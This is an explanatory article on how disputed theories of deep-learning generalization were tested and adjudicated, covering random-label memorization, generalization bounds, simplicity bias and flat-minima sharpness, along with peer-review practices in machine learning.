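# How contested deep learning theories were adjudicated and what alignment research can learn from it

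## What a theory of deep learning tries to explain, and how such claims are published and checked

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence behind today's chatbots, image generators and translation systems. It uses neural networks, which are programs whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers. A training procedure adjusts those numbers step by step until the program's outputs fit a collection of examples. Engineers found most of the procedures in use by trial and error, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) note in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, and theory still plays little part in their daily work. A theory of deep learning tries to explain why the procedure works, and in particular why a network gives good outputs for cases that were not among its examples.

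Between 2015 and 2020, researchers put forward several such theories. Some held that training succeeds when it ends in a flat minimum, a setting of the network's numbers that still works when they change slightly. The information bottleneck theory held that networks learn by discarding information about their inputs. According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, large networks train well because they contain small parts that started with lucky values. Work on double descent reported that errors on new data fall, rise and then fall again as networks grow. Other researchers challenged all four. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems behave as people intend, now rely on similar claims about what happens inside AI models, so these disputes matter to them too.

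### Networks, training and error

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by an adjustable number called a weight and adds up the products, usually along with another adjustable number called a bias. It then applies a fixed nonlinear function, called the activation function, to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. Without the activation function, any number of layers would reduce to a single linear formula.

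Two activation functions matter here, the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) and the rectified linear unit (ReLU). Tanh maps any sum to a value between −1 and 1 and levels off at both ends, so a sum of 2 gives about 0.96 and a sum of 4 gives about 0.999. ReLU gives zero for a negative sum and leaves a positive sum unchanged, so its output has no upper limit.

A very small network shows how training works. Suppose the task is to output a number's distance from zero, so 2 and −2 should both give 2. The network has one input, two ReLU neurons in a middle layer, one output and no biases. The weights into the two neurons start at 1 and −1, and their weights to the output both start at 0.5. For the input 2, the first neuron computes 2, and the second computes 0 because its weighted input, −2, is negative. The output is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1, but it should be 2.

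The loss is a number that measures how wrong the output is. Here it can be the squared difference from the right answer, (1 − 2)² = 1. Calculus then gives the gradient, which is, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight grew. For the active neuron the rates are −2 for the incoming weight and −4 for the outgoing one. For the inactive neuron both are zero. Training moves every weight against its gradient:

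new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the size of the step. With a learning rate of 0.1, the incoming weight goes from 1 to 1.2 and the outgoing weight from 0.5 to 0.9. The output becomes 2.16 and the loss drops from 1 to about 0.03. With a learning rate of 0.5, the step overshoots, and the output jumps to 10 and the loss to 64.

Real networks have millions or billions of weights, and calculating the gradient over all the examples at every step would take too much compute. Engineers therefore use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which calculates each step from a small random batch of examples and takes many thousands of steps.

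Training error is the error that remains on the examples used for training. Generalization is how well a trained network performs on data it was not trained on. To measure it, researchers hold some examples back and compute the network's error on those, which is called the test error. The toy network might train on 2 and −3 and be tested on 5.

Simon and colleagues point out that researchers can record every weight, activation, gradient and loss value, and that few sciences can repeat their experiments so easily. They see complexity as the obstacle, because many quantities change together, in ways that depend on the settings and on data that nobody knows how to describe simply. A doubtful result about a neural network is therefore usually easy to check, at least for a small network, and when an error lasted for years, the reason was rarely that researchers couldn't get the evidence.

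### Why generalization was a puzzle

Suppose someone takes ten slightly inaccurate measurements of a quantity that follows a straight line. A straight line has two adjustable numbers (parameters) and will miss most of the points by a little. A polynomial of degree nine has ten parameters and can pass through all ten points exactly. Its training error is zero, but it overfits, which means it has fitted the measurement errors along with the trend, and it may swing far from the line between the points.

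The textbook account of the problem is the bias-variance tradeoff. A model that is too simple cannot express the real pattern (bias), while one that is too flexible changes too much with the particular sample it is trained on (variance), so the best model lies somewhere in between. It follows that larger and more complex models should generalize worse. Nguyen's *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* lists this expectation among the classical intuitions that deep learning contradicts. Modern networks are often overparameterized, meaning that they have more adjustable weights than they need to fit the training data exactly. By the classical account they should behave like the degree-nine polynomial, but in practice they often do well on new data, and larger ones often do better.

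Classical models avoided overfitting either because they were too limited to memorize their data or because the statistician added regularization, such as an explicit penalty on complicated solutions. Researchers at first assumed that deep networks avoided overfitting for the same reasons. NeurIPS (2026), one of the field's main conferences, describes this assumption as the common wisdom at the time of a 2016 paper that it now presents as an exemplary negative result.

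If the toy network had bias terms and a thousand neurons in its middle layer, it could give the right answers for 2 and −3 and nearly any answer for 5. Countless settings of the weights would fit the training examples perfectly, so the training error would be the same for those that work on new inputs and those that don't. Yet SGD tends to find the ones that do. Researchers call a training method's tendency to pick some solutions over others that fit equally well its inductive bias, and most theories of generalization are proposals about what that bias is and where it comes from.

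The answer must also involve the data, because the no-free-lunch theorem rules out any method that generalizes well on arbitrary data. Deep learning therefore has to exploit some structure that real images, sounds and texts share. There is still no settled account, and in April 2026 Simon and colleagues listed as an open problem whether deep networks minimize some precise notion of complexity among the functions that fit their data.

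### From preprint to public argument

A claim in machine learning usually appears first as a preprint, a paper posted online before other experts have reviewed it. Most preprints go to arXiv, which has long been the main channel for circulating papers before peer review in physics, mathematics and computer science (CERN Courier, 2026). Its volunteer moderators check that a submission is on topic and meets basic scholarly standards, but they do not review its results.

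Formal review then happens mostly at conferences. The best known are NeurIPS (Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICLR (International Conference on Learning Representations) and ICML (International Conference on Machine Learning). Conferences in this field review full-length papers, typically rank as high as journals or higher, and are the final place of publication (Rao, Payan and colleagues, 2025, *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review*). About three reviewers read and score each paper, the authors reply, and an area chair weighs the reports and recommends a decision.

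In explaining its 2027 submission rules, ICLR says that reviewers judge a paper on correctness and significance. Correctness is mostly objective but can take a huge amount of work to verify, while significance is a matter of the community's taste. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) estimates that a proper review takes about two hours, which is enough to read a paper closely but hardly enough to retrain its networks.

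In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS tested the consistency of its reviewing by sending a sample of submissions to two independent committees. Both times, according to Arbuzov and colleagues, the second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree on about a quarter of their choices, so review does better than chance, but not by a wide margin. In 2021 the two committees agreed on only 3 of the 25 to 29 papers that each chose to highlight. Agreement also doesn't show that a paper is correct, since both committees can be wrong. Acceptance is therefore modest evidence for a contested theory, and a prize or a highlighted talk adds less than one might suppose.

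The conferences have also grown fast. ICLR had roughly 490 submissions in 2017, according to *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026). For its 2026 meeting, ICLR (2026) reported 19,525 submissions and 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers, and it accepted 5,355 papers (27.4%). NeurIPS submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) says that growth makes review noisier because the organizers must recruit less experienced people and cover more topics. Some reviewers also use AI for part of the reading. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that 22.5% of surveyed ICML 2026 reviewers who were forbidden to use language models said they had used one anyway.

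Much of this reviewing leaves a public record. OpenReview, a website created in 2013, hosts the review process for all three conferences, and each has chosen how much to show. ICLR, which Rao and colleagues call fully open, publishes every submission, the reviews of both accepted and rejected papers, and comments from anyone. NeurIPS is partially open and by default publishes the reviews of accepted papers only. ICML kept its reviews closed until 2025. Years later, an outsider may be able to find out when someone objected to an ICLR paper and how its authors replied, but objections to ICML papers from before 2025 may have left no public record. Among the 2,385 people who completed the survey by Rao and colleagues, about 75% said they sometimes found public reviews or comments useful for papers they had neither written nor reviewed. Only about 30% of authors said that outside comments had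 helped them improve a paper, compared with about 60% in a similar survey in 2013.

Claims also spread through invited talks, blog posts, social media and the press, often before review has finished. Objections spread the same way, partly because they have no better outlet. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that machine learning conferences cannot properly correct a paper they have accepted, because they have no editorial board that can remove it, no standard way to attach a correction, and no prominent place for a refutation. In one of their examples, the inventors of an optimizer (a rule for turning gradients into weight changes) reported in 2024 that it beat the standard one. Another researcher found that the inventors had tuned the standard optimizer badly, but reported this only on Twitter, on the grounds that the field would not value a publication about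 it.

The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which invites researchers to repeat published results, began as a small experiment at ICLR in 2018 and became an official NeurIPS track in 2026, according to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*. Also in 2026, NeurIPS let authors label a submission "Negative Results", with a high bar for significance and originality. Neither option existed at NeurIPS when the theories of 2015 to 2020 were new, so critiques of them had to compete for space as ordinary papers.

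### Four parts of a claim

A paper about deep learning often makes several claims that need different evidence. Suppose researchers train networks of various depths to classify photographs, and find that those with more layers make fewer test errors. This is an observation. Their explanation is that the later layers combine shapes which the earlier layers detect, and that this lowers the error. If they write that depth also helps on speech and text, they are making a claim about scope, or how generally the result holds. If they advise engineers to spend their money on more layers instead of more data, they are drawing a practical implication.

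The cases that Schaeffer and colleagues collect include a failure of each part. (They are critics in two of these disputes, on brain-like neurons and on generated data, so they give the critics' side.) The claim about the optimizer failed at the observation, because its advantage depended on comparison with a badly tuned competing optimizer.

In research on navigation, several teams reported that networks trained to keep track of their own position develop neurons like those in the mammalian brain. They concluded that the task was the cause. The resemblance was real, but this explanation failed. Schaeffer and other critics traced the resemblance to choices the teams had made in building the networks, not to the task.

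Generative models degrade when each one trains only on the output of the model just before it. Critics found little or no degradation when models trained on a more realistic mixture of real and generated data. The widely reported warning that generative models will quickly degrade as they train on earlier models' output was therefore too broad.

One disputed implication came from an award-winning ICML 2022 paper, which recommended a way of condensing training data to train models that protect privacy. Other researchers showed that this technique protected privacy no better than a naive alternative, and that a standard method performed better.

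Nguyen similarly distinguishes two kinds of reproducibility. A result is reproducible in the narrow sense if repeating the experiment gives similar numbers, and in the wider sense if the conclusion still holds when the experimental setup changes. A successful repetition therefore supports the observation but adds little support for the rest of the claim. Explanations are the hardest part to settle because, as Nguyen notes, several plausible ones may account for the same behavior, and researchers often propose them only after seeing it. The more telling test is an intervention, in which researchers remove the supposed cause, keep everything else fixed, and see whether the effect goes away.

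Adjudication, the process by which a field accepts, rejects or narrows a disputed claim, can therefore end differently for each part. The parts are still partly dependent, because if the observation turns out to be an error, there is nothing to explain. But an observation can hold up after the explanation that made it famous has been rejected. So can an implication, since engineers may keep using a method that works after researchers have rejected the original explanation of why it works.

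## Networks that fit random labels, 2016 to 2026

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image-recognition networks on photographs with randomly chosen labels. One frog might be labeled "truck" and the next "ship", so a network could reduce its training error only by memorizing the labels. The networks memorized nearly all of them. The same networks generalize well when the labels are true, and the standard theory could not distinguish the two cases. Other researchers accepted the observation almost at once, but researchers still disagree about how much of that theory has to change.

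### The experiment

Most of the tests used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Zhang and colleagues trained small versions of two image networks, Inception and AlexNet, and two plainer networks, one with a single hidden layer of 512 neurons and one with three such layers. They trained each network on the true labels and again on random ones, with the same settings.

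They also switched two forms of regularization on and off. Data augmentation here meant training on randomly cropped copies of the images, and weight decay pulls all the weights toward zero. The plain networks had only weight decay.

| Network | Weights | Test error, true labels, regularized | Test error, true labels, unregularized | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
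| Inception (small) | 1,649,402 | 10.95% | 14.25% | 0% | 90.22% |
| AlexNet (small) | 1,387,786 | 18.78% | 23.93% | 0.18% | 90.14% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 46.65% | 47.61% | 0% | 89.52% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 49.61% | 49.49% | 0.66% | 89.39% |

Networks trained on random labels did no better on test images than guessing among the ten classes, which gives a 90% error. Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. The networks could even fit images made of random pixels. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

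Regularization mattered less than commonly believed. Without it, Inception's test error rose by about three percentage points but was still 76 points below that of random guessing. The effect was larger on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. Removing all regularization there raised the test error of a bigger Inception network from 22% to 40%, compared with 99.9% for guessing. That network also fitted 95% of a million random labels. However, AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10.

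ICLR's reviewers gave *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* scores of 10, 9 and 10, the meta-review called it "groundbreaking", and it won a best paper award in 2017, according to Hartford's slides of the same title. The slides also quote a dissenter who had "expected to like this paper".

### Why bounds on capacity became uninformative

Learning theorists try to prove generalization bounds, which are guarantees of the form

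test error ≤ training error + complexity term

that hold with high probability over the random choice of training examples. In the classical bounds the complexity term measures capacity, meaning how many different functions the network could represent. It depends on the network, the number of examples and sometimes the images, but never on the labels.

When the unregularized Inception network is trained on random labels, its training error is 0 and its test error is about 90%. The bound has to hold in this case too, so its complexity term must be at least 0.9. With the true labels, the network, the images and their number are the same, so the term is still at least 0.9. Training error is again 0, so the bound can guarantee only that test error is below some figure of 90% or more, while the measured error is 14%. A better proof cannot fix a bound of this kind, because its complexity term has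 to cover both cases.

Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of capacity, shows the same thing in a formula. Suppose there are two classes, +1 and −1, and give each of n images xᵢ a random label σᵢ. The measure is

R = average over random labelings of [ max over functions h of (1/n) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ) ]

Each product σᵢh(xᵢ) is 1 when the function matches the random label and −1 when it doesn't. If the network can match every labeling, all the products are 1 and so is R. The resulting bound on the error rate is at least 1, which is uninformative because no error rate exceeds 1. The VC dimension, the largest number of points that a model can label in every possible way, gives no useful bound for the same reason. Uniform stability, which measures how much a training method's output can change when one example changes, also fails for this reason, again without regard to the labels.

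Zhang and colleagues also proved that memorizing takes surprisingly few weights. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and 2n + d weights can give any desired outputs on n examples with d input numbers each. The proof first uses d weights to project the examples onto separate points on a line. It then assigns one neuron to each example, in order along the line, and makes that neuron switch on just before its example. The first neuron's output weight can then be set to get the first example right, the second neuron's to get the second right without changing the first, and so on. For CIFAR-10, which they cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colors, this comes to about 102,000 weights. Every network in the table has more than ten times as many.

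Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020), in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?*, drew the practical conclusion that a network's training performance could reveal "nothing at all" about its test performance.

### Learning real data is different from memorizing noise

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) accepted that networks can fit random labels but argued that they need not memorize when the data contain patterns to learn. They trained a network for a single pass through the data from 100 different starting points. On real data, it got some examples right in almost every run and others wrong in almost every run. When they replaced the images with noise, how often the network got each example right varied only about as much as chance would predict. If the network were memorizing by rote, all examples should be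 about equally hard, so the easy ones in the real data suggest that it was using patterns they share.

In another test they randomized between 20% and 80% of the labels and tracked accuracy on correctly labeled images held out from training. Accuracy peaked before the network had fitted the training set, then fell as the network fitted the wrong labels. Networks therefore learn simple patterns first and memorize the remaining examples later. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, concludes that there is now sufficient evidence for this order. It also gives a plausible mechanism: weight changes from wrongly labeled examples point in different directions and partly cancel, while those from a shared pattern add up.

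Arpit and colleagues also found a larger role for regularization. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, considerably slowed the memorization of random labels but did little harm to learning on real ones. AlexNet's failure to fit random labels when trained with weight decay is consistent with this.

The order of learning explains why stopping early helps when labels are noisy, but not why a network that trains to the end and fits every example still generalizes. Arpit and colleagues said that this remained unclear, but concluded that any measure of capacity that ignores the data was unlikely to explain it.

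### The dispute over uniform convergence

Theorists usually bound the gap between training and test error with uniform convergence, which limits the gap for every function in a set at once, so the limit holds for whichever function training selects. The random-label experiment showed that this bound is useless if the set contains every function the network can represent. Theorists responded by hoping to shrink the set to functions that SGD actually reaches, such as those whose weights stay close to their starting values.

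In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) trained five-layer networks on growing samples of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With ten times the data, test error fell to about 37% of its former value, but two prominent new bounds grew almost fivefold. This happened when SGD computed each step from a single example, and the mismatch was less severe with larger batches.

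They then built a case in which the technique provably fails, even for a linear classifier. Each input has a short informative part, which determines the class, and a long part that is pure noise, with many more dimensions than there are training examples. Training learns the right weights for the informative part, but the weights on the noise part are a sum of the training examples' noise, each multiplied by the sign of its label. A new example's noise is almost unrelated to that sum, so it hardly affects the output, and the classifier is nearly always correct.

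Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example makes the classifier get all of them wrong, because the noise now matches the stored sum with the opposite sign. The noise is symmetric, so the altered set was exactly as likely to be drawn as the original. A uniform bound may fail on a small fraction of data sets, but each classifier has its own altered set, and together these are too many to exclude. The bound therefore has to hold for some classifier with almost no test error on a data set where that classifier's error is 100%, so it comes out close to 1. This is true even when the set of functions is restricted to classifiers that training produces, all of them with tiny test errors.

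A neural network behaved the same way. Nagarajan and Kolter trained one with 100,000 hidden neurons to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions. It classified new points well, and its accuracy improved with more training data. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified every moved point.

The result covers only bounds that restrict the gap in both directions, as existing techniques do, and only training without explicit regularization. The data were artificial, and it is a conjecture that networks trained on photographs have the same structure. The result also doesn't contradict the older theorem that a problem is learnable only if uniform convergence holds. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that the theorem is about learnability in general, while the puzzle is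 about a particular algorithm on a particular distribution of data.

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy replied in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (2020). They applied uniform convergence to a simpler stand-in for the trained classifier, then bounded the trained classifier's error in terms of the stand-in's. They didn't dispute that uniform convergence fails when applied directly to such classifiers. Nagarajan and Kolter had considered a stand-in themselves. Deleting the weights on the noise leaves an accurate classifier with a good bound, but they objected that this wouldn't fully explain why the original generalizes. So the two sides disagree less about the mathematics than about what counts as an explanation. The stand-in can be enough for a guarantee, but explaining why the stored noise is harmless requires a further argument.

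### Bounds based on description length

Another family of bounds avoids the random-label problem because it measures the function that training found, and not all the functions it might have found. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives a simple version:

test error ≤ training error + √[ (ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ]

Here n is the number of training examples and δ is the probability that the bound fails. P is the weight the theorist assigns to each possible function before seeing the data, and the weights sum to at most 1. A natural choice is to give a function that takes C bits to describe a weight of about 2⁻ᶜ, so functions with shorter descriptions get more weight.

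With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and δ = 5%, the bound adds about 10 percentage points to the training error for a function that takes 1,400 bits to describe, and 26 points for one that takes 10,000 bits. Writing out Inception's 1.65 million weights at 32 bits each would add some 1,900 points, so the bound is useful only if the trained network can be compressed. Random labels can't be compressed, because recording 50,000 random choices among ten classes takes about 166,000 bits. The bound for a network that has memorized them therefore exceeds 100%, which is correct, since the network does no better than guessing on new images.

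PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from a single network to a probability distribution over networks (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). If many slightly different settings of the weights work equally well, the weights can be specified less precisely, using fewer bits. Wilson writes that Dziugaite and Roy showed in 2017 that such a bound is informative for networks trained on real MNIST labels and uninformative for those trained on noisy ones. By 2022 Lotfi and colleagues could guarantee, with at least 95% probability, that a network with millions of weights had an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. The regularized Inception network of 2016 had a measured error of 11%, so this guarantee is close to what good networks achieve.

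Wilson concludes that deep learning never required anyone to rethink generalization. The bounds rest on principles that are decades old, and much simpler models show the same behavior. A polynomial of degree 150 can fit pure noise and still generalize on structured data if a penalty makes it prefer low-degree terms. A Gaussian process, an older type of statistical model, reproduces the result of the CIFAR-10 experiment with partly random labels. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues restated their case in *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* and proposed that any good measure of generalization must differ between real and randomized data. Wilson points out that PAC-Bayes passes this test and that they discuss it in a single sentence.

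This is right about the principles but a little harsh on the 2016 paper. Zhang and colleagues had also fitted CIFAR-10 exactly with a kernel method, another older technique, and got a test error of 46%, well below the 90% expected from guessing. They wrote that generalization isn't easy to understand even in linear models. The informative calculations for MNIST and CIFAR-10 also came after their paper, and perhaps because of it. Wilson grants that the older frameworks must not have been widely known.

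A more serious limit is that the bounds show that a network which fits its data and compresses well will generalize, but they don't explain why training produces such a network. In 2019, Nagarajan and Kolter noted that the numerically informative bounds applied only to networks that researchers had compressed, randomized or otherwise modified. They suspected that these changes removed the stored noise that causes uniform convergence to fail.

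### Where the preference for simple functions comes from

Mingard, Rees and colleagues looked for the answer in a problem small enough to analyze almost completely (*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, 2025). Their networks learned functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and return yes or no. There are 128 possible combinations of inputs, and the networks trained on 64 of them. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions agree with all 64 training answers, and a learner that chose among them at random would do no better than chance on the other 64 combinations.

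The researchers set an untrained network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded the resulting function each time. They measured a function's complexity, K, by how short a standard compression method could make its list of 128 answers. The probability of getting a particular function fell roughly as 2⁻ᴷ. Because the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2ᴷ, the network is about equally likely to produce a function at any level of complexity. A learner that didn't favor individual simple functions would almost always produce a complex one, since nearly all functions are complex.

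Many researchers had suspected that neural networks are biased toward simple functions, but they couldn't vary the bias to test its effect. Mingard and colleagues weakened it in networks with tanh neurons by drawing the starting weights from a much wider range. These networks still fitted the training data perfectly, but they generalized much worse when the target function was simple. Even the weakened bias made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one, but that wasn't enough to offset how quickly the number of possible functions grows with complexity.

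This experiment changed the supposed cause directly, so it is better evidence than a correlation, although a wider range of starting weights could also change other things about training. Networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern but were too large for the full calculation.

In the experiment, SGD found functions about as complex as the untrained networks' preference would predict, so much of the bias seems to exist before training starts. Wilson cites supporting results in which gradient descent without random batches does nearly as well as SGD. In some tests, so does guessing weights at random until a set fits the training data. Mingard and colleagues allow that SGD may add useful biases of its own, especially in learning which features of the data matter.

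Mingard, Rees and colleagues titled their 2023 preprint *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* The journal version's title turns the question into a statement, but the paper also reports that there is "no consensus" on why overparameterized networks work so well.

### Compression as a measurement

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, proposed a way to measure a network's description length without compressing its weights. In their method, a hypothetical sender transmits the training labels in blocks to a receiver who already has the images and the training program. Both train a network on the labels sent so far and use it to predict the next block. The better the predictions, the fewer bits the block takes. The prequential regret is the total number of bits sent minus the number needed to encode the same labels with the final network,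 and it serves as a proxy for the network's description length.

Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the regret correlated at 0.92 with the gap between training and test error. The best of the six rival measures reached 0.72. Results for 99 networks on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, were about as strong, except for three networks that had barely learned their training data.

The correlation is partly expected, because each block tests the network on labels it hasn't yet trained on, so the regret partly measures generalization. The regret is convenient to use because it needs no separate test set, but its correlation with generalization is weaker evidence that compression is the cause.

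The version of the accompanying theorem for training without randomness provides no usable guarantee. It uses the probability that a random split of the data would put the errors in the test set, and rules out only outcomes whose probability falls below a threshold. For a network with no training errors that gets every test example wrong, the probability is one divided by the number of possible splits. The threshold is that fraction multiplied by factors smaller than one, because the proof also includes a penalty for describing the split. The probability is therefore always above the threshold, so the bound can't exclude a test error of 100%, however small the regret.

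### Which questions have answers

Theorists now have a good answer, in principle, to how a model with more weights than examples can avoid overfitting. A large model avoids it if the function it learns has a short description, however many weights the model has. Small networks are demonstrably biased toward such functions, and informative generalization bounds exist for some larger ones.

There has been less progress on bounds for networks exactly as SGD leaves them. Nagarajan and Kolter asked that such a bound be small, change with width and depth as the actual error does, grow with the share of random labels, and shrink with more data at the same rate as the error. No bound met all of these conditions in 2019, and the successes since then have mostly come from compressing the trained network. Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks often compress better than smaller ones.

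Engineers mostly want to know which of two networks that generalize will generalize better. Mingard and colleagues deliberately set this question aside because a general preference for simplicity is too coarse to answer it.

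## Flat minima and the search for a measure that predicts generalization, 2016 to 2026

Flatness is the property researchers have studied most as a predictor of which network will generalize better. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, moving toward a minimum, where no small change to the weights reduces it further. A minimum is flat if the loss stays low when the weights change slightly, and sharp if it rises steeply. Many researchers have believed that flat minima generalize better, and that SGD finds them because its steps are partly random. Experiments since 2017 have weakened both claims, although training methods designed to find flat minima often work well.

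### Large batches and sharp minima

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber developed the idea in the 1990s, most fully in *Flat Minima* (1997). Their argument, like the PAC-Bayes bounds in the previous section, was based on description length, since the weights at a flat minimum can be written with fewer digits. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) notes that they also argued a minimum should be equally flat for every weight, because flatness alone doesn't guarantee a short description.

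Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, revived the idea to explain why networks trained with large batches did worse on new data. Engineers wanted to compute each step from more examples because many processors can share the work of a large batch. Keskar and colleagues trained six networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TIMIT, a set of speech recordings. They trained each network five times with batches of 256 examples and five times with batches of a tenth of the training data (5,000 images for each CIFAR dataset). Every run continued until the loss stopped improving.

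To measure sharpness, they searched a small box around each solution for the highest loss:

sharpness = 100 × (highest loss in the box − loss at the solution) / (1 + loss at the solution)

Each weight w could move by up to 0.001 × (|w| + 1), so a weight of 1 could change by 0.002.

| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
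|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.9 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.8 | 422 |

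The large-batch networks fitted their training data about as well as the others, but their solutions were roughly 9 to 220 times as sharp.

Keskar and colleagues suggested that noise leads small-batch training to flatter minima. A gradient computed from a few examples only approximates the gradient on all the data, and these random errors might knock the weights out of a sharp minimum but not out of a flat one. To explore this, they trained with small batches, saved the weights after each pass through the data, and continued from each saved point with large batches. Runs that switched early ended in sharp minima with poor test accuracy, while those that switched late ended in flatter minima with good accuracy.

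Another of their results fits the explanation less well. They retrained the four image networks on randomly shifted, rotated and mirrored pictures. The large-batch versions then came within two percentage points of the small-batch versions' accuracy, and exceeded it in two cases. But their sharpness was still between 103 and 469, far above the small-batch values, which is hard to explain if sharpness had lowered their accuracy before.

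*Train longer, generalize better* (2017) offered a simpler explanation, attributing the gap to the fact that larger batches mean fewer training steps in each pass through the data. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), training for more steps could close the gap completely. The survey also describes training on ImageNet with batches of up to 8,192 images and no loss of accuracy, after adjustments to the learning rate.

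### One function, many degrees of sharpness

Six months after the large-batch experiments, *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed a basic flaw in the usual definitions of sharpness. Dividing the weight into a ReLU neuron by ten and multiplying the weight out of it by ten can change the network's sharpness, even though the network still computes exactly the same function and so has the same test error.

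A network with two weights is enough to show this. Its only neuron has incoming weight v and outgoing weight w, both positive, so for the input 1 the output is vw. If the right answer is 1, the loss can be

L = (vw − 1)² / 2

The points (v, w) = (1, 1) and (0.1, 10) both have zero loss and give the same output for every input. Raising v by 0.01 from (1, 1) changes the output to 1.01 and the loss to 0.00005. The same increase from (0.1, 10) changes the output to 1.1 and the loss to 0.005, which is a hundred times as large.

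The standard way to measure curvature in several directions at once uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. At any minimum of this loss, the Hessian is

[ w²  1 ]
[ 1  v² ]

Its eigenvalues are 0, in the direction that leaves the product vw unchanged, and v² + w², in the steepest direction. The largest curvature is therefore 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (0.1, 10).

Dinh and colleagues proved that any minimum with some curvature in a ReLU network can be matched by another that computes the same function but whose largest curvature exceeds any chosen number. They also found that every minimum is infinitely flat under Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's definition, which they interpreted as the volume of the connected region of low loss around a minimum. In the two-weight model, for example, the solutions lie on the endless curve vw = 1, and the strip of low loss around it has infinite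 area.

This refutes the claim that sharpness, as researchers then defined it, determines how well a network generalizes. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces such lopsided copies. If training takes very small steps in the two-weight model, v² − w² stays constant, so a network that starts with equal positive weights ends at (1, 1). Dinh and colleagues accepted that, among solutions found by standard training, those that generalize well tend to be flatter, and they asked for a better definition of sharpness.

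One remedy is to measure each change relative to the size of the weight. If both weights grow by 1%, the output is 1.01 × 1.01 = 1.0201 from (1, 1) and 0.101 × 10.1 = 1.0201 from (0.1, 10), so the two copies are equally sharp by this measure. The box Keskar and colleagues used does this only in part, because of the added 1. With it, (0.1, 10) still comes out about nine times as sharp as (1, 1). In 2021 Kwon and colleagues introduced adaptive sharpness, a family of measures that rescaling does not change at all.

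### Ranking thousands of networks

By 2019, researchers had proposed dozens of measures to predict generalization, but had usually tested each on only a handful of networks. That year, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues compared more than 40 measures on over 10,000 networks in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. The main set had 2,187 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of seven settings with three values each, including batch size, learning rate, depth and width. Nearly all reached the same low training loss, so training loss could not be used to predict which networks generalized better.

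They scored each measure by rank correlation. For every pair of networks, they checked whether the network with the higher value also had the larger gap between training and test error. A score of 1 means the measure ordered every pair correctly, −1 means it ordered every pair wrongly, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

A measure of sharpness relative to weight size scored 0.48, meaning it ordered about 74% of pairs correctly. A version that ignored weight size when changing the weights scored 0.40. The number of weights scored −0.18, so larger networks tended to have smaller gaps, contrary to the classical account. A well-known bound based on the norms of the layers' weights scored −0.54. For comparison, the true gap with a little random noise added scored 0.71.

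Jiang and colleagues warned that such correlations can mislead. For example, a higher learning rate might reduce both sharpness and test error without either affecting the other. They therefore also compared networks that differed in only one setting and averaged the results. Sharpness relative to weight size again did well and had a positive score for each of the seven settings.

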